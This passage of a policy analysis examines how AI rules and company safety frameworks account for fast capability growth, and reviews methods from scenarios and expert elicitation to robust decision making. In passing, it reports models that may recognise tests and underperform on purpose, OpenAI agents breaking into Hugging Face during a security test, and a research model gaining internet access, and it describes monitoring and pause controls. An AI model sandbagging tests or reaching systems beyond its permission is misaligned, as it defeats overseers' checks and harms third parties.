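In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the gains from improvements such as better prompts, access to tools, software that lets a model work in several steps, and fine-tuning. They compared these improvements by estimating how much more training computation would have raised the model's score by the same amount. If a new tool helps as much as training with five times the computation, its "compute-equivalent gain" is 5.

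Most of the surveyed improvements had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Developing one typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures come from 2023 models and particular benchmarks, and combining several improvements doesn't simply multiply their gains. Large improvements of this kind continued after 2023. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that training models to reason had a gain of about 10 on some benchmarks.

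Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and later fine-tunes it with 1% more. If the gain is 5, the model performs like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶, which is above California's threshold, but its actual total is 3.03 × 10²⁵. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates normal progress with computation and algorithms each improving threefold a year, for a combined factor of nine. At that pace, a gain of 5 is worth about nine months of progress, and a gain of 20 about 16 months. A test run without the improvement would be out of date by that much.

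Developers try to reduce the problem through elicitation, which means testing models with good tools and plenty of computation, but they can use only tools they have or can foresee. Some models may also recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers this possibility in a separate section.

Tests can also miss a problem because they are too short. In July 2026, OpenAI let some staff use a model built for long-running tasks, and they saw new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access and used the failures to write new tests. People were now giving the model longer jobs, although it had not become more capable since the original tests.

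The companies also have better models than the ones they sell. On 30 September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Two months later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

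An official who bases a baseline on products on sale will therefore set it below the capabilities of the best existing systems. This may not matter much at first for a rule about consumer products, since customers can't use unreleased models. It matters more for model theft, accidents inside the companies, and any forecast of what customers will be using two years later.

### What the safety frameworks require

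Some early frameworks explicitly allowed for growth. In 2023 OpenAI promised new tests whenever "effective compute", meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, more than doubled. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no good way to measure those improvements. Its staff also had to informally forecast how much a model's results would improve before the next round of tests.

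Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The old version set capability levels and the safeguards required at each. The new one separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because Anthropic no longer wanted to commit to stopping alone while competitors went ahead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, concluded that honesty about such constraints was better than commitments the company wouldn't keep, but that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic and its competitors behaved.

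Under the current text, from July 2026, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. These separate analyses matter because, if METR's latest trend continued, the longest task AI can complete would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. But Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly" more capable.

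One of Anthropic's thresholds is unusual because it measures the speed of progress. The company will treat AI research as automated if it sees or expects twice the normal rate of progress, AI has plausibly caused much of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely. In its example, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at double speed. A developer can cross this threshold before any single model reaches a dangerous level, which gives the developer some warning. Applying the threshold requires a reliable estimate of normal progress, which is harder to make once AI is doing much of the work.

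Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest mechanism for handling capability growth between tests. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards, and sets an alert threshold below each one. The alert is meant to go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose scores on a relevant test rise by five points a month and the next assessment is four months away. The alert threshold then has to be at least 20 points below the critical level. If scores start rising twice as fast, a model could gain those 20 points in two months, so Google would have to test more often or lower the threshold.

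Google says it may do either if progress has made its safety buffer inadequate. It also tests models with extra software and computation, to cover systems that people will probably build with them. But the framework doesn't specify the size of the buffer or how long a test result stays valid. After a model's first release, Google does a new full assessment only if a later version is materially better and the improvement could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. Better tools made by customers wouldn't count as a new version, although Google also monitors how people use its models after release.

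Google's standard can also change as competitors release models. When Google decides whether a misuse risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If competitors release equally capable models with few safeguards, Google may judge that its own release adds little risk. Its standard for releasing the same model could therefore loosen over time.

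The EU has a Code of Practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, from July 2025, deals with capability growth more directly than the company policies do. Developers who follow it do a full risk assessment before release and lighter tests at points they set in advance, which can be based on time, computation or the stage of development. They update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. Their safety margin has to allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment".

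The Code also asks developers to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. METR (2025) published an example framework for companies following the Code, with a section for these timelines. The official impact assessments lacked this kind of forecast. However, the developer sets the tiers and makes the estimate, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a safety margin is large enough.

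| | What leads to a new assessment | How long a result lasts | Margin for later improvement | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A significantly more capable public model or riskier internal one | Three to six months between reports | No stated size | An expected doubling in the pace of progress can cross a threshold |
| Google, April 2026 | A new frontier model, or a materially better version | No fixed period | Alert thresholds below the critical levels | Implied by the alert thresholds |
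| EU Code, July 2025 | Release, and points set in advance | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Required, but the developer chooses the size | Estimated date of reaching a higher risk tier |
| OpenAI, April 2025, under revision | A new frontier model, an unexpected gain, or a major change in access | Until a change makes the old report inapplicable | Tests should approximate what a determined attacker could achieve | Since December 2025, plans for new models to pose "high" risk |

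None of these texts assumes that capability stays fixed, which is an improvement on the impact assessments of 2021 and 2023. But they include a margin for growth without specifying whether it covers three months of progress or a year. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale", in which case a margin calculated from steady progress would be too small.

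### How OpenAI revised its framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was already designed to respond to higher capability. In December 2025 the company began planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*. This is a simple way to allow for growth, because the company doesn't have to wait for a test to show that it needs stronger safeguards.

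In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release and keeping its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

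Before the summer, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models of a certain capability or higher used tools. For Astra, it extended this to all tool use. If the system raised a highest-priority alert and staff couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the activity.

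OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computation as the work being monitored, though it said the figure varied a lot between tasks. At that rate, a company that spent $1 billion a year running such models would pay about $200 million to monitor them, and more as it ran them more. OpenAI's estimate is one of the few published figures for a safety cost that rises with capability. It gave no figure for the cost of the pauses.

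OpenAI also said it would revise the framework. Most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI denied that the changes were simply a reaction to the break-in and presented them as part of a general tightening as models improved, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The finding about Astra gives this account some support, since it came from a threshold already in the framework. But the framework had not led OpenAI to secure its research systems well enough before the break-in.

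OpenAI had to stop again from 20 September to 1 October, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, like those used for aircraft and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration, partly because new complexity appears at each level of capability.

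OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had divided its safeguards into three stages. During research, frontier models train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model then has to pass one review before staff can use it in their work and another before the public can use it. Under the older approach, the most important check came just before release, when a model might already have been running inside the company for months.

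Other companies and governments have the same problem. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) reports that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. A framework reviewed once a year can't keep up if the main dangers change within months. OpenAI's new reviews are tied to the model instead of the calendar, so they should come more often when development speeds up, but they still depend on the reviewers knowing what to look for.

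The companies are also considering limits on the pace of development. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the subject by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards work before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that one measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

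Unlike a count of operations, perplexity improves when a developer finds a better algorithm, so algorithmic progress wouldn't make a perplexity threshold outdated. The threshold would miss most of what a model gains from tools or from more time to work on a problem. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests and has not yet said where the first threshold should be.

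## How can an analysis represent capability growth explicitly?

An analyst who does not know how fast AI capabilities will grow can still account for growth by calculating each option's costs and benefits under several growth paths and checking whether the best option changes. Most methods for doing this are decades old, and analysts already use them for problems such as nuclear safety and climate change.

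### Five steps

The steps below use the rule for AI financial advisers as an example.

1. Choose a measure of capability that is tied to the rule. For financial advice, it could be the share of real customer files on which the AI's advice would pass a review by the regulator. A general index of AI progress is a worse choice because it may rise when models get better at mathematics.
2. Project the measure as a range that gets wider each year, with at least a slow path and a fast one.
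3. Link the measure to each of the four terms: harm, the share averted, compliance cost and forgone benefit.
4. Calculate the net present value of every option on every path, including the option of no rule.
5. Report which assumption changes the ranking of the options, and how far it has to move to do so.

The third step is the hardest, but it can also make uncertainty about capability growth easier to handle. Suppose harm grows by 10% (an invented figure) each time the length of task that AI can complete doubles. With METR's doubling times of 7 months and 3.6 months, harm would grow by 18% or 37% a year. After three years, the two forecasts of task length would differ by a factor of 29, but harm would be 1.6 or 2.6 times its original level, a difference of only a factor of 1.6. If harm instead doubled with every doubling of task length, the forecasts of harm would also differ by a factor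 of 29, so the link between task length and harm needs as much evidence as the forecast of task length.

### The EU estimate with changing costs

In the EU study's high case for 2025, Renda and colleagues multiplied 389,741 units by a unit cost of €29,277 to get €11.4 billion, before any deduction for existing practice. The unit cost includes €7,764 for human oversight, made up of €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's time, €500 for software and €864 for staff time. They weren't confident in the oversight figure because they didn't know what kind of oversight would count as meaningful or whether companies would have to redesign their systems.

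Suppose AI takes over more of the other work, so that every cost except oversight falls by 20% a year for five years:

(€21,513 × 0.8⁵ + €7,764) × 389,741 ≈ €5.8 billion

Now suppose that oversight costs rise by 30% a year, because systems make more decisions, and the rest stays fixed:

(€21,513 + €7,764 × 1.3⁵) × 389,741 ≈ €19.6 billion

Both rates are illustrative, and neither total is an estimate of what companies spent. With these rates, the study left out more uncertainty than it reported. The two totals differ by a factor of 3.4, while the two sales forecasts behind the study's published range differ by a factor of 2.1.

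The next table adds a middle rate for each cost.

| Total in 2025, € billion | Oversight fixed | Oversight +15% a year | Oversight +30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other costs fixed | 11.4 | 14.5 | 19.6 |
| Other costs −10% a year | 8.0 | 11.0 | 16.2 |
| Other costs −20% a year | 5.8 | 8.8 | 14.0 |

These nine results are not equally plausible. The AI progress that makes paperwork cheaper may also lead systems to make more decisions, so both costs may change quickly or neither may. If so, the relevant results are those on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and the range shrinks to €11.0–14.0 billion. The original €11.4 billion is inside that range only because two large changes nearly cancel out.

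### Which methods are available?

An analyst can carry out the five steps with one of the methods below or with several together.

| Method | What the analyst supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Changing baseline | One forecast of AI without the rule, year by year | One net present value |
| Scenarios | A few contrasting futures | One result per future |
| Expert elicitation | Experts and precise questions | Estimates with ranges |
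| Simulation | A probability distribution for each input | The chance of each result |
| Break-even analysis | A model and one input to vary | The value at which the decision changes |
| Value of information | Probabilities, and the result of each option | The most that a study is worth |
| Robust decision making | Many futures and several options | The option that does tolerably in most of them |

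### A changing baseline

The method closest to current practice is to follow the European Commission's advice and write a separate baseline for each year. Each baseline covers what AI systems would do without the rule and which safety tests companies would run anyway. This method produces an ordinary net present value, so it is easy to fit into an existing assessment.

Its weakness is that it replaces one assumed path with another. OMB's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a short guide for American agencies, can make this worse because defining the baseline is its second step and describing uncertainty is its ninth. An official who follows the steps in order may settle on one path for AI long before considering what happens if it is wrong. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that public governance of AI can't depend on a single forecast of progress to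 2030.

### Scenarios

A scenario is a consistent story about one possible future. Officials choose a few scenarios that differ in ways that matter for the rule, estimate the four terms in each, and compare the options.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures as a shared baseline for all departments, so British officials no longer have to invent their own scenarios. In the two slowest, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. In the next two, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and in the fastest, it outperforms experts at nearly all of them. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so officials can add a proposed rule and see what it changes. However, a baseline normally includes existing laws, so officials may have to add those back.

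All five futures assume that capability will grow. Even the lowest capability score represents systems "substantially more capable than those available today". A department that assumes constant capability until 2030 therefore assumes less progress than the government's slowest scenario does.

The two slowest scenarios also show why an analysis needs to represent capability separately from adoption and security. Both have the lowest capability score, but they differ in other ways. In "Slow Burn", companies give AI little autonomy and defenders mostly keep up with attackers. In "Open Frontier", models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best, more people use AI, and attackers generally outpace defenders. The same rule could therefore avert very different amounts of harm in the two scenarios.

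The scenarios have some weaknesses as inputs to a cost-benefit analysis. The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities, so officials can't calculate an average result across them. It also gives no costs or harms for any particular rule, and asks departments to work out what each scenario would mean for their own area. The full narratives end in 2030, followed by a short, much less certain outlook to 2040, but an assessment of a rule starting in 2027 would run to 2037. The scenarios also generally assume that better AI leads to more use, which the office lists as a limitation.

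Officials elsewhere can start from the four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published by the OECD. The scenarios range from stalled to accelerated progress. Including a stall lets officials keep something close to the fixed-capability case as one possibility among several.

### Asking experts

When nobody has measured the link between capability and harm, analysts can ask experts to estimate it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way to do this. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. In each, the yearly damage is a product of four factors:

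Damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team first estimated the factors for attackers who use little or no AI. It then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could complete a particular task from a hacking benchmark, and repeated the question for harder tasks. The answers link benchmark results to damage in dollars. When a new model completes one of the tasks, an analyst can look up the expected damage without having predicted when that would happen. An analyst who wants to estimate the damage in year six still needs a forecast of AI capabilities.

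Human experts made these estimates for only one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five task levels. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered a second time. According to Murray and colleagues, the process takes weeks or months.

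The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. In almost all of the nine attack models, the range of possible damage also widened as capability rose. This is a reason to doubt any ten-year forecast whose range stays the same width throughout. Some answers were odd. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure without AI, and another expert gave the same answer for every task level.

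For the other eight kinds of attack, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts. When the team also tried this on the ransomware case, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human estimates of the total increase in damage were more than ten times the model's. Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth, but an agency that replaced its experts with a language model might get a much lower estimate of harm without noticing.

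Analysts also need to ask experts questions whose answers fit into the calculation. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on European AI policy, asked experts how likely the AI Act's approach was to prove future-proof as general-purpose AI improved. Of the experts, 43% chose the middle of the scale, 34% leaned towards likely and 24% towards unlikely. An official can't use an answer of "neutral" to calculate a net present value. It would be more useful to ask what share of discriminatory hiring systems the required tests will catch in 2030.

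### Simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. An analyst can then report, for example, that a rule has a 70% chance of producing a net benefit.

The inputs are probability distributions, which analysts often build from three numbers: a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. A common formula for the mean, and one that Murray and colleagues used for quantities, is:

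Mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

In a separate estimate of certification costs for the EU study, Renda and colleagues assumed that testing a product would cost €10,000, although costs in the other industries they looked at ranged from €100 to €1 million. If €10,000 is the most likely value and the other two are the limits, the mean is about €173,000, so using the most likely value instead would make the estimate 17 times too low. But almost all of that mean comes from the upper limit, and lowering the limit to €100,000 would reduce the mean to about €23,000. The average from a simulation can therefore look precise even when it depends mostly on a careless guess about an extreme case.

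Analysts also have to decide which inputs move together. Treating two costs as independent can make the range far too wide, as in the EU recalculation. It can also make the range too narrow, for instance if harm and forgone benefit both grow faster than expected and both make the same option worse. Murray and colleagues partly addressed this by drawing all the inputs for each run from a single expert, so an expert who was pessimistic about one factor stayed pessimistic about the others.

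### Break-even analysis

In a break-even analysis, officials look for switching values, such as the growth in harm at which the full rule for financial advisers becomes worthwhile. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 already instructs American agencies to do this for benefits they can't quantify, under the name "threshold analysis".

In the EU estimate, if all other costs fall by 20% a year, oversight costs have to rise by about 23% a year for the total to stay at €11.4 billion. People who run these systems may be able to judge whether 23% is too high, even if they couldn't have forecast the rate themselves.

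The method also works for probabilities. In the financial adviser example, the full rule gains €157 million in Case A, where the tests keep working, and loses €137 million in Case B, where they don't. The lighter rule gains €104 million in Case A and loses €19 million in Case B. If those are the only two possibilities, having no rule is best when Case A has a probability below 16%, the lighter rule is best from 16% to 69%, and the full rule is best above 69%. Two ministers who put the probability at 30% and 60% should therefore both choose the lighter rule.

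A break-even point for one input is valid only while the other inputs keep the values the analyst assumed. The 23% becomes zero if the other costs don't fall. Analysts can address this by reporting a second break-even point, calculated with a different value for the next most important input.

### Is it worth finding out more?

A government can sometimes pay for a study before it decides. The value of information is how much the study would improve the expected result, and it is positive only if some finding would change the decision.

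Suppose Case A and Case B are equally likely. The lighter rule then has the highest expected value, €42 million. If officials could learn for certain which case was true, they would adopt the full rule in Case A and no rule in Case B, which would raise the expected value to €78 million. Perfect information is therefore worth about €36 million.

Any real study would sometimes be wrong, and a pilot that identified the right case 80% of the time would be worth about €9 million. If the pilot indicated Case A, the full rule would be the best choice, and if it indicated Case B, the lighter rule would still be slightly better than none. A pilot that cost €2 million would be worth paying for, unless the delay cost more than the pilot gained. If officials were already 95% sure of Case A, even perfect information would be worth only €7 million.

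These values depend on estimated probabilities and on the assumption that the two cases cover everything that might happen. The method is still useful for comparing studies. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues similarly argue that, for AI testing, a model of how harm comes about can show which uncertainties are largest and where another test would help most. For the adviser rule, research into whether the tests will still catch bad advice in five years is probably worth more than another survey of how long the paperwork takes.

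### Robust decision making

All the probabilities above could be wrong. Robust decision making is a method for choosing when people can't agree on probabilities. Lempert and Popper trace it to their work in the early 1990s at RAND, an American research organisation, on climate change and the transition from communism in eastern Europe. *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2006) proposed using computers to find actions that make sense today when nobody can predict the long-term future. The main steps, described in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019), are to test each option on a very large number of possible futures, identify the kinds of future in which it fails, and use them to design a better option.

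A small version of this fits in a spreadsheet. For the financial adviser rule, suppose the value of the harm averted changes by −10%, 0%, 10% or 20% a year, compliance cost by −10%, 0% or 10%, and forgone benefit by 0%, 10% or 20%. These rates combine to give 36 futures. As before, the same rates apply to both versions of the rule, over ten years at a 3.5% discount rate.

| | No rule | Lighter rule | Full rule |
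|---|---|---|---|
| Futures in which it is the best option | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Futures in which it has a net benefit | – | 24 | 11 |
| Most it falls short of the best option | €123 million | €43 million | €155 million |

The lighter rule is the robust option here because it is never more than €43 million worse than the best choice. In all 12 futures in which it loses money, the amount of harm it averts stays flat or shrinks. The regulator should therefore track how much bad advice the tests prevent and worry less about growth in compliance costs.

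The counts in the table depend on which futures the analyst included, so they are not probabilities. If the analyst had included more futures in which the tests stop working, having no rule would have looked better. The method also tends to favour moderate options, and a government confident of Case A would give up €52 million by choosing the lighter rule.

Several recent works recommend this approach for AI. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that policies built on one set of assumptions either stall because people can't agree on the assumptions or fail when the future doesn't match them. It proposes testing company safety policies against hundreds of futures. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a forum post, suggests using existing software to generate thousands of futures. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026)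 applies the idea to governments deciding which emergency measures to prepare. It recommends measures that are useful in many futures, cheap protection against the worst ones, and a new review whenever events cross a warning threshold agreed in advance.

### Would the numbers mean anything?

These methods may replace an honest simplification with false precision. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet, even after far more work than most agencies could do. Fixed-capability estimates, such as the British one, look just as precise, though. Rounding the results and showing several paths makes readers less likely to mistake them for measurements. Numerical forecasts are also easier to check later. Reviewers can tell whether damage rose tenfold as predicted, which they can't do if the forecast was only that it would rise "significantly".

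The weak connection between benchmarks and harm is a more serious problem. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an early trial that linked benchmark scores to the chance of creating working malware, concluded that benchmarks need to match risk models more closely. In the later cyber study, the experts' estimates rose faster with task difficulty on one benchmark than on the other, and the team couldn't tell whether the first was more relevant or just had a wider range of tasks. The estimates of rising attacks also assume that defences don't improve. Where a regulator has records of actual harm, such as complaints or accident reports, an analyst should use them to check the link between benchmarks and harm. Without such records, a break-even point is easier to defend than a forecast.

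Shared scenarios make it harder for a department to pick a forecast that suits it, but they cover only the second of the five steps. A department that accepts the shared capability path can still choose how strongly harm responds to it, and that choice may matter more than the forecast. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) argues that no policy analysis is free of value judgements, so analysts should aim to make their choices visible and open to challenge. In practice, that means publishing the spreadsheet so that an opponent can change one number and see how the result changes.

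Small agencies couldn't recruit nine experts for a two-round study of every rule, but they don't need to, because Circular A-4 calls for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty only when a rule's effects reach $1 billion a year. The EU recalculation, by contrast, takes three lines of arithmetic and uses only figures the study had already published.

### A minimum standard

Every assessment of an AI rule could include one page that states in a sentence what the analysis assumes about AI capabilities over the period it covers, shows the results for two alternative capability paths next to the original result, and gives the break-even point. One path should make the rule look better and the other worse, and officials should choose both before they calculate anything.

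The page for the EU study might look like this. It uses the high sales forecast and keeps the study's assumptions that 10% of systems are high-risk and that existing practice covers 36% of the cost.

| Item | High-risk systems in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Complying takes as much work per system in 2025 as in 2020, apart from what companies already do |
| Result on that assumption | €726 million |
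| Path 1: all costs except oversight fall by 20% a year | About €370 million |
| Path 2: oversight costs rise by 30% a year | About €1.25 billion |
| Break-even point | The law has to prevent harm worth €726 million that year, or €370 million or €1.25 billion on the other paths, plus the value of any benefits it delays |

This page would have shown legislators how much harm the AI Act had to prevent to be worthwhile, and that this amount could vary more than threefold depending on how AI changed the work of compliance. It could not have shown whether the Act was worthwhile, because the European Commission put no money value on the harm the Act would prevent.

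When officials do have a value for harm, the two paths should change all four terms, since correcting only one can make the estimate worse. An official who leaves a term fixed should give a reason. An official analyzing a rule on CV-screening software, for example, might reasonably hold the cost of physical security constant.

The page would need little new guidance. The UK government's manual already has sections on sensitivity analysis and switching values, and the Commission requires a list of assumptions in an annex. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists "Ineffectiveness at assessing transformational change" among the problems with British appraisals and promises better guidance. The Treasury could add a standard page for AI rules at the same time, with the Government Office for Science's scenarios as the default source for the two paths.

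## Should rules come early, wait, or take effect when AI reaches a set capability?

If AI capabilities never changed, a rule would have the same net benefit or loss every year, so a government should either start it at once or never start it. Waiting makes sense only if something changes. In Case A of the financial adviser example, the rule loses €3 million in year one and €0.2 million in year two, then produces a larger gain each year. If it worked just as well when introduced late, starting it in year three would raise its ten-year value from €157 million to €160 million. Analysts who hold capability fixed can't find this option, because they project the same loss every year.

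Economists have mostly studied the related question of how fast society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Rules that delay or limit a product are one way to slow adoption.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a company wants to launch an AI system that has an 80% chance of being safe. A safe system is worth €10 million a year to society, and a harmful one costs €30 million a year. One year is enough to find out whether the system is safe, either by studying it before launch or by watching people use it. The table shows totals over ten years, without discounting.

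| Total over ten years, € million | Launch now | Wait one year |
|---|---|---|
| Society can withdraw the system, and study reveals the harm | 74 | 72 |
| Society can withdraw the system, but only use reveals the harm | 74 | 66 |
| Society can't withdraw the system, but study reveals the harm | 20 | 72 |
| Society can't withdraw the system, and only use reveals the harm | 20 | 18 |

Waiting is much better in only one row, where a launch is irreversible and people can learn about the harm without launching. Economic models of AI adoption give conflicting advice largely because their assumptions match different rows.

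Capability growth matters most in that same row. If capability stays fixed, waiting costs society an expected €2 million in the first year and avoids €54 million of expected harm later. If the system's benefits and harms both grow by 25% a year, waiting still costs €2 million but avoids €194 million. An analyst who held capability fixed would undervalue the delay by a factor of almost four.

### Models in which time brings information

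*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology's productivity grows faster, but people might misuse it and cause serious damage. Society learns about this risk over time, whether or not anyone adopts the technology. A sector that adopts it may be unable to switch back.

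The best policy in this model is gradual adoption, typically at an increasing pace. A few sectors adopt the technology first, and more follow as years pass without bad news. Surprisingly, faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, because faster growth then increases the damage from being stuck with a harmful technology, as in the example above.

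In the model, companies adopt AI too quickly if they don't bear all the damage they cause. A single rule for every sector helps but generally doesn't produce the best result, which is an argument against applying one start date to both hospital software and customer-service chatbots.

### Models in which only use brings information

Gans (2024) argues that if society learns about AI's harms by using it, adopting it sooner is generally better, because problems come to light earlier and people can react to them. The argument is stronger if they can reverse the adoption. OpenAI learned this way in July 2026, when staff use of a long-running model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. Gans also warns that legal uncertainty can discourage innovation, citing a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

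A trial can provide some of this information while exposing fewer people to possible harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models one developer over two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its product to everyone, to a sample of users or to nobody. In the second, it can release the product widely or withdraw it, and withdrawal ends the harm.

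If the trial produces information, an unregulated developer releases the product in the second period when:

u − Eˢ(φᵢ²) ≥ Eᵈ(φₑ²)

Here u is the product's value to a user, and φᵢ² is the harm to that user, such as bad choices the product encourages. Eˢ denotes society's estimate. The left side is therefore the most a user would pay. On the right, φₑ² is the harm to other people, and Eᵈ denotes the developer's estimate.

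From society's point of view, the developer is wrong to count only the outside harm it suffers itself, and it is more optimistic than everyone else about how large outside harm will be. Suppose the product is worth €100 to a user and does €20 of harm to that user, leaving €80. The developer releases it if it expects to suffer €30 of outside harm per user, even if the regulator expects all of society to suffer €200.

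The standard remedy, a tax equal to the expected damage, doesn't produce the best result here because the regulator can't observe what the developer believes. Charging for actual damage afterwards doesn't work either, since an optimistic developer expects to pay little. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the regulator can reach the best outcome by controlling the release directly. It either approves the product or requires a trial of a set size, then uses what it has learned to approve or withdraw the product.

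In the model, the chance of learning something from a trial rises with its size. The chance is (μ/κ)^α, where μ is the number of people in the trial, κ is the number needed to be certain of learning something, and α is between 0 and 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, the chance with 2,500 people is 50%.

This approach has precedents. Britain's financial regulator set up a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015, in which companies test new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have since done something similar. For AI, though, the model has a weakness that most official assessments share. It holds the product's long-run harm constant across both periods, and the trial only helps people estimate that harm. If the company releases a more capable version after the trial, the regulator may be approving a different product from the one in the trial.

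### A speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In the model, an AI company decides in each period how far to scale up its technology and can never scale back down. Both scaling and the passage of time reveal whether the technology is good or bad. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is biased towards scaling because it ignores some of the harm or captures an unusually large part of the gains.

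The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge, using only the information it has. It makes that path the legal maximum and updates it as evidence arrives. For example, it might allow a million users in the first year and raise the limit to five million in the second only if reports of harm stay low.

A company that privately receives bad news may go slower than the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society does at least as well when this happens, so the regulator can't end up worse off than if it had controlled the technology itself. No tax or other rule in the model has a better worst case. They also show that the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. Their earlier model, *Robust Technology Regulation (2024)*, linked similar reasoning to regulatory sandboxes.

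The limit with the best worst case isn't always the best choice, because it may delay useful products for little benefit if a disaster is very unlikely. The regulator also needs to measure how far a company has scaled, which is easy if scale means the number of users but hard if it means capability. And the model includes only one company, so it doesn't account for a foreign competitor that ignores the limit.

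### When the risk is already known

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considered a harder choice, between faster growth and human extinction. Nobody learns anything in his simplest model, because people know the risk from the start. AI raises consumption by a rate g each year, and each year has a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses T, the number of years to run AI before stopping for good. It maximises:

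e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first part is the chance of surviving T years. The second is the value people get from their consumption by then, where c₀ is consumption at the start. Society should stop when:

V(c) = g / δ

V(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and benefit less from additional income.

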